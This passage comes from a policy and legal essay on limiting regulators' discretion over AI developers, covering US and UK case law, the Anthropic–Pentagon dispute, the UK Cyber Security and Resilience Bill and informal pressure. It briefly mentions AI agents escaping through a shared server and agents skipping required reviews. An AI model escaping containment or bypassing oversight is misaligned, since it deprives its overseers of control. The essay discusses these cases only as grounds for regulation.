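The containment order is on this list, but an order to remove the shared server through which OpenAI's agents escaped is not. Adding "any other measure the regulator considers appropriate" would cover that order, but it would also make the rest of the list pointless. The statute could instead let the regulator add new kinds of measures by regulation, with the legislature's approval. That might take months, but meanwhile the regulator could keep the model disconnected until the company chose to remove the server.

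A stated purpose limits why officials may use the list. If the purpose is to prevent serious harm to people outside the company, an official cannot lawfully suspend a model to help a domestic rival or to punish criticism of the government. Stating a purpose takes almost no time, but it achieves little if the purpose is as broad as "national security", because officials can link most decisions about a powerful technology to national security.

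Proportionality requires the regulator to choose a measure whose burden matches the danger, and to prefer a milder one if it would work equally well. Comparing alternatives takes time, and the regulator may know too little about the company's systems to do it properly. In an emergency, the law could require the regulator to check only whether an obviously milder measure was available, and to complete the full comparison within a week or two.

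### Criteria and reasons

If the regulator publishes its criteria for judging a sandbox, accepting evidence and choosing which company to examine first, it will find it harder to treat two similar companies differently. But a company that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it, and an attacker can learn which weaknesses officials do not look for. The regulator could publish the factors it weighs and keep the detailed tests secret.

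Because Davis counted inaction as a choice, the criteria should also cover decisions to leave a company alone. If officials kept a short written record of each alert they closed without acting, an auditor could compare those decisions later.

Written reasons are the most useful of these devices for the effort they take. An official with a good case can usually state it in a page or two within hours. Writing it down often exposes gaps, and the company learns what it has to answer or fix. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic shows how much a company loses without written reasons.

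Secret evidence makes it harder for a regulator to give reasons, but legal procedures exist for handling it. In some British cases a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret material and argues for the affected party. The advocate generally may not discuss the case with that party after seeing the material, so a developer might never be able to point out a simple technical mistake. A statute can reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to tell the developer at least the gist of the danger.

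### What a hearing costs

A hearing before an order prevents some mistakes but leaves the public exposed while it lasts. Suppose that it reduces the chance of a mistaken order by *m*, and that a mistaken order costs *C*. It delays the order by *t* days, on each of which there is a chance *h* of a loss *L* that the order would have prevented. Holding the hearing first is worth the delay when

*m* × *C* > *t* × *h* × *L*.

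The company in the earlier example loses $500,000 a day, or $45 million over a 90-day order. If a hearing cuts the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points, it is worth $9 million. If the chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.1% a day, each day of delay has an expected cost of $1 million, so the hearing has to take less than nine days to be worthwhile. At 1% a day, it would have to take less than one day, so the regulator should act first and hear the company afterwards, which shifts the cost of the delay to the company.

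The same calculation is also a reason to hold a hearing soon after an urgent order, since the company bears the burden of every extra day. The hearing is more useful if the reviewer is independent, because an official who has just signed an order is unlikely to find fault with it.

Reports to the legislature are slower and rarely help the company concerned, but they are useful for revealing patterns, such as an agency always acting against the same developer. Committees that receive secret material can see such a pattern even when the public cannot, but they need staff who understand the material.

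### Legal limits in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may let officials fill in the details if its statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has used this test to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

The Court confirmed how lenient the test is in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission collects charges from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The challengers objected that Congress had set no upper limit on these charges. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. She concluded that it had, partly because the agency could raise only what was "sufficient"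 for the kinds of service that the statute described.

A power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk would very probably pass this test. Even a much vaguer power might, since the Court has long allowed agencies to regulate in the "public interest". Congress therefore cannot count on the courts to reject a statute that gives officials too much discretion.

*Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it helps companies less than its reputation suggests. The Court also recognised that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion, for example with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then establishes the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Whether a statute says "necessary to prevent" or "appropriate to address" can therefore determine how closely a court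 examines an order.

Courts review the agency's reasoning under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. The agency must have considered the important aspects of the problem and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its order. The judge looks at the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot add better ones later. An official who suspended one company's model but ignored an identical danger at a rival would have to explain the difference. If the evidence were mixed, though, a judge would normally uphold the order.

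Congress can exempt a power from this standard, as it largely did for export controls. A company can then mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded the statute.

### The supply-chain case

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how quickly those remaining protections work. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

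The designation singled out Anthropic and threatened its business with the many companies that work for the military, so it raised the same fear of punishment by regulation as an individual requirement would. It was not itself an individual requirement, because it did not order Anthropic to do anything.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes whose orders are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction against one designation and the President's instruction. She thought Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and had denied it a fair procedure. She delayed the injunction for a week to give the government time to appeal.

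The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its own purchases during an armed conflict. For the time being, Anthropic had won against most of the government but not against the Pentagon. The court set an early hearing for May.

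The case shows that a judge can stop a government action against one developer within weeks, even when officials invoke national security. But Anthropic had unusually good evidence because senior officials had attacked it in public, and a judge would have less evidence to consider if officials were more discreet.

Seventeen days from lawsuit to injunction is fast for a court, but it would have been too slow in June. If Anthropic had sued over the export-control order on the day it arrived and a judge had moved at the same speed, the injunction would have come on 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted the controls. Another week's delay for an appeal would have pushed it to 6 July, five days after customers started using Fable again. An injunction also cannot bring back customers who left in the meantime, and Judge Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

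A legislature could shorten the wait by requiring a judge to rule on temporary relief within, say, five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company generally could not challenge a provisional order until a final order followed.

### Legal limits in Britain

Britain's Parliament can delegate as much power as it likes, so Britain has no equivalent of the intelligible-principle test. The courts instead control how ministers and regulators use the powers Parliament gives them.

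Officials must use a power for the purpose of the Act that created it. In the leading case, *Padfield* (1968), a minister refused to send a complaint from dairy farmers about milk prices to an investigating committee. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate the aims of the Act. The rule therefore also covers failures to act, and a regulator that ignored a dangerous sandbox for political reasons might have to reconsider.

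A court can also set aside an irrational decision, meaning one that no reasonable authority could have made or one with a serious flaw in its logic. This test is hard for a company to meet, because two competent engineers may disagree about a sandbox, and a regulator that follows either of them is not irrational.

Human rights law can be more demanding. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a company can argue that an order interferes with its possessions, and the court then examines proportionality itself. Judges ask four questions:

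- whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting the right;
- whether the measure has a rational connection to that aim;
- whether a less intrusive measure would have done without unacceptably weakening the result;
- whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the company and the public.

The Supreme Court applied these questions to an order against one company in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury had barred British financial businesses from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because it feared the bank was financing Iran's nuclear programme. The court ruled that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case before issuing the order. It also found the order disproportionate, because the danger came from Iranian banks in general and the Treasury had not justified singling out one.

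That reasoning would help an AI developer whose rivals had released equally capable models, but not the company with the doubtful sandbox if everyone else's sandbox was sound. Delay was again a problem, since the ruling came three years and eight months after the order.

Under the Human Rights Act, courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down, and it stays in force until Parliament changes it. So in Britain too, the wording of the power matters more than any later lawsuit.

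### Minister, regulator or judge

A minister can act fastest, sees secret intelligence and answers to voters or an elected legislature. Those are good reasons to give a minister the most urgent decisions, but a minister also has allies, critics and elections to think about. Lutnick's remark that Anthropic was "back on the right side" shows how easily a judgement about safety can sound like one about loyalty.

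An independent regulator can build up technical staff and treat similar cases consistently over time. It has less reason to reward political friends, though it may grow too close to the industry, as critics of bank supervision warn. It can also be slow, as the FCA's three-year delay over Beauforce shows. Independence is less secure in the United States than in Britain, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened the President's power to dismiss agency heads.

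A judge has no stake in the industry and must give reasons. American judges can grant a temporary order within hours. But a judge has no engineers, sees only the cases that someone brings, and may trust the government's experts when the evidence is technical. The court also does not monitor the sandbox after the hearing ends.

The best arrangement probably divides the decisions among ministers, a regulator and a judge. Ministers could set the level of risk the public should accept, in general terms and before any particular company is in trouble. The regulator could apply that level to individual companies and make short urgent orders, and the judge could decide within days whether an urgent order should continue. This costs more than letting one person decide, and the three could disagree during an emergency. The regulator's order could stay in force until the judge rules, so that a disagreement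 wouldn't leave the public unprotected.

### The British clause of October 2026

The British government has recently asked Parliament for new powers over AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 rules on protecting the computer systems of essential services such as energy, health, transport and drinking water.

On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the government would consider strengthening the Bill against new threats. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes an objection from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI: "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government tabled an amendment a week later, and critics began to complain that it went too far.

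Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for refusing. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier, wherever that developer is based. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller may be describing what triggers the power, and Smith the measures it allows.

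On either account, the clause is mainly a power to investigate. Neither account mentions a power to take a model offline, so the clause probably could not support the containment order. Broad discretion is therefore less alarming here than in a shutdown power, although intrusive tests can still be expensive and expose trade secrets.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the power's purpose is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. That purpose is fairly narrow, so officials would have trouble using it to justify a demand for a developer's commercial plans.

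The trigger is less satisfactory. Miller, whose company has found its own AI agents skipping required reviews, points out that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. A company that monitored its agents carelessly might therefore escape an inquiry that a more careful one would face. When MPs debated the clause, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Drafting is often abstract at this stage, but without even one example, he has not shown the power's limits. Miller adds that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. OpenAI's June alert, which came before any outside damage, suggests that this is a serious omission.

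The government has left much of the structuring of this discretion until later. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow. Consultation would let developers challenge vague terms, and regulations are easier to update than an Act. But Parliament normally has to accept or reject regulations as a whole, and it very rarely rejects them. It would be safer to put the definition of an incident, the permitted kinds of test and a route of appeal in the Act, and leave technical details to the regulations.

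Parliament also had less chance than usual to examine the clause. The government tabled it on 19 October. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page shows that the Commons had already passed the Bill on 16 June. Two specialist Lords committees, on the constitution and on delegated powers, had reported by 21 July, and the Lords had finished the sittings listed for their committee stage on 3 September. Smith predicted that peers and MPs would get only one real chance to scrutinise the clause. MPs debated it after the Lords had added it, but they could no longer go through it line by line in committee.

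### Other powers in the same Bill

Another part of the Bill comes closer to a power to impose individual requirements. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the aerospace and security trade association ADS, explains that the minister could instruct regulators and the organisations they oversee to isolate high-risk systems and improve their monitoring. The minister could presumably direct an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent, and might be able to direct the agent's developer too if it became a critical supplier, as Smith thinks possible.

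The government's summary of when it may give directions is broad. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an August amendment that refers to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A court would find few limits in those words alone, so much depends on the detailed conditions for each direction and on who can see the direction.

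In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise directions that the government had redacted for security reasons, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer raised that answer again two weeks later in a point of order, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). A spoken assurance does not bind the next minister, but the Bill could require the government to send unredacted directions to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see secret material.

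Peers have raised similar worries about the Bill's reporting rules, which would let the minister change, by regulation, what the official reports on the regime must cover. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power, following a recommendation of the delegated powers committee (UK Parliament, amendment paper for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The concern is understandable, because a report is a weak check on the minister if the minister can choose what it covers.

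Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments before the AI clause and 48 from Lord Holmes, who objected to a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance. The government rejected Lord Birt's proposal to replace the patchwork of regulators with a single Office for Cyber Resilience. This would make consistent treatment easier, but it would not by itself limit what the minister could direct.

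### The government's defence

The government mainly argues that the state must be able to find out for itself what went wrong. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that Britain cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. In a speech the same day, he called this a question of "democratic power" as well as security, because the public cannot control important technologies if its government cannot.

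The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, depends on companies' cooperation for access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models, and the institute had only recently resumed its work on them. Access that another government can end is a poor basis for national security. A British legal order to hand over a model would not fully solve this, because the US government might order an American developer not to comply.

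The worldwide reach is also easier to defend than it sounds. As Smith herself notes, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer, so a clause limited to British companies would achieve almost nothing. The link to essential services gives Britain reasonable grounds to ask questions, at least when a foreign model has disrupted a British hospital or power station. Those grounds are weaker if one minor British customer is enough to bring a developer's entire business under the clause. Westminster Brief reports that the government has told Parliament the scope of the existing rules is "precise" and that it regulates only where it must. Requiring that the developer's model contributed materially to a serious incident would keep the new clause closer to that description.

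Smith's strongest practical objection is that developers may release their models late in Britain or not at all. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must account for much of its 7%. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a rough upper estimate of what stricter AI regulation might add, and a power to investigate serious incidents should add less.

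IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called the Bill "upcoming" at the start of December, so it had apparently not yet become law. There was still time to publish the missing examples, though perhaps not to redraft the clause.

### "Guardrails for Growth"

Some British legislators want to go much further than investigation. In September, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute.

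According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would be able to require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, delay or prohibit a launch, and suspend services whose risks the company cannot control. These powers would apply during development, so the regulator could make the containment order before the model had any customers.

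The list of proposed measures is fairly clear, but the committee has left the hardest limits for later legislation. "High-risk" needs a definition, and the committee puts the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm first among ten weaknesses in British law. A power to pause training would also be difficult to use against a company that trains its models in Texas. A British regulator could threaten to keep the finished model off the British market, but the training would continue.

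The committee's most useful proposal for limiting discretion is its division of responsibility. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' limits. Engineers would therefore not have to settle a question of values, and politicians would not choose which companies the regulator acts against. This works only if ministers set the limits in advance, because a minister who could change them during a pending case would in effect be choosing the company.

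### Informal pressure

Every limit on formal orders makes informal requests more attractive to the regulator. An order under a well-drafted statute requires a finding, written reasons, a hearing and a report, while a phone call requires none of these. A company that expects an order if it refuses may comply with the informal request. The company also avoids bad publicity this way, so neither side has much reason to disclose the request.

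It is uncertain how often limits have this effect. American scholars have long suspected that agencies issue informal guidance to avoid the burdens of making rules. Connor Raso tested this in a 2010 article, *Strategic or Sincere?*, and found little sign that agencies did so often. He studied guidance to whole industries, which leaves a public document behind. Private requests to one company leave much less evidence, so a researcher could easily miss them. British companies accepted 27 requirements "voluntarily" for each one the FCA imposed, and OpenAI decided to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases show that informal influence can be important where formal power exists, but they do not show that procedural limits caused it.

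Informal contact also has advantages. Tim Wu, in his 2011 article *Agency Threats*, defended warnings and informal threats as a way to regulate industries that are changing too fast for good rules. An official can ask a company to wait a few days while both sides work out what a test result means, and drop the request if the result was a false alarm. A formal order would publicly count against the company even if the regulator soon revoked it.

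Some pressure is plainly legitimate. Narayan publicly told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. That statement applied to every company, and anyone could disagree with it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke privately to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in late November and pressed them on the pace of AI. A head of government should be able to do that, and there is no report that he threatened either company. But if British ministers could suspend models, the companies might take the same conversation as a warning.

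American courts offer only partial protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not coerce it in order to punish or suppress speech. The NRA, a gun-rights group, claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's frontier AI office, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. A developer could rely on this case if officials punished it for its opinions, but probably not if they privately pressed it to delay a risky product for safety reasons.

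Proof is a further obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, social media users blamed government pressure for the removal of their posts. The Court turned them away because they had not adequately shown that the government's requests, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals or would cause new ones. An AI company's customers would face the same difficulty if a model arrived late, since the developer would usually have some safety reason of its own for waiting.

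A statute can make some informal pressure visible without banning informal talks between officials and companies. It could apply only when an official asks a named company to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The official would have to record the request, say whether it was voluntary and confirm that refusal would not count against the company. If the company agreed, the two sides would write down the terms and an end date, and the regulator would publish at least the number of such agreements. If the company refused, the official could still cite the underlying danger in a later order, but could not cite the refusal.

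Officials could evade these rules by choosing their words carefully, and a company that wants government contracts may never complain. So the formal route also has to be quick enough that an honest official has little reason to avoid it. A regulator should be able to pause one test for a week by giving a page of written reasons, with a hearing held during that week. If pausing a test took as much paperwork as withdrawing a product from the market, most officials would phone the company and ask informally instead.
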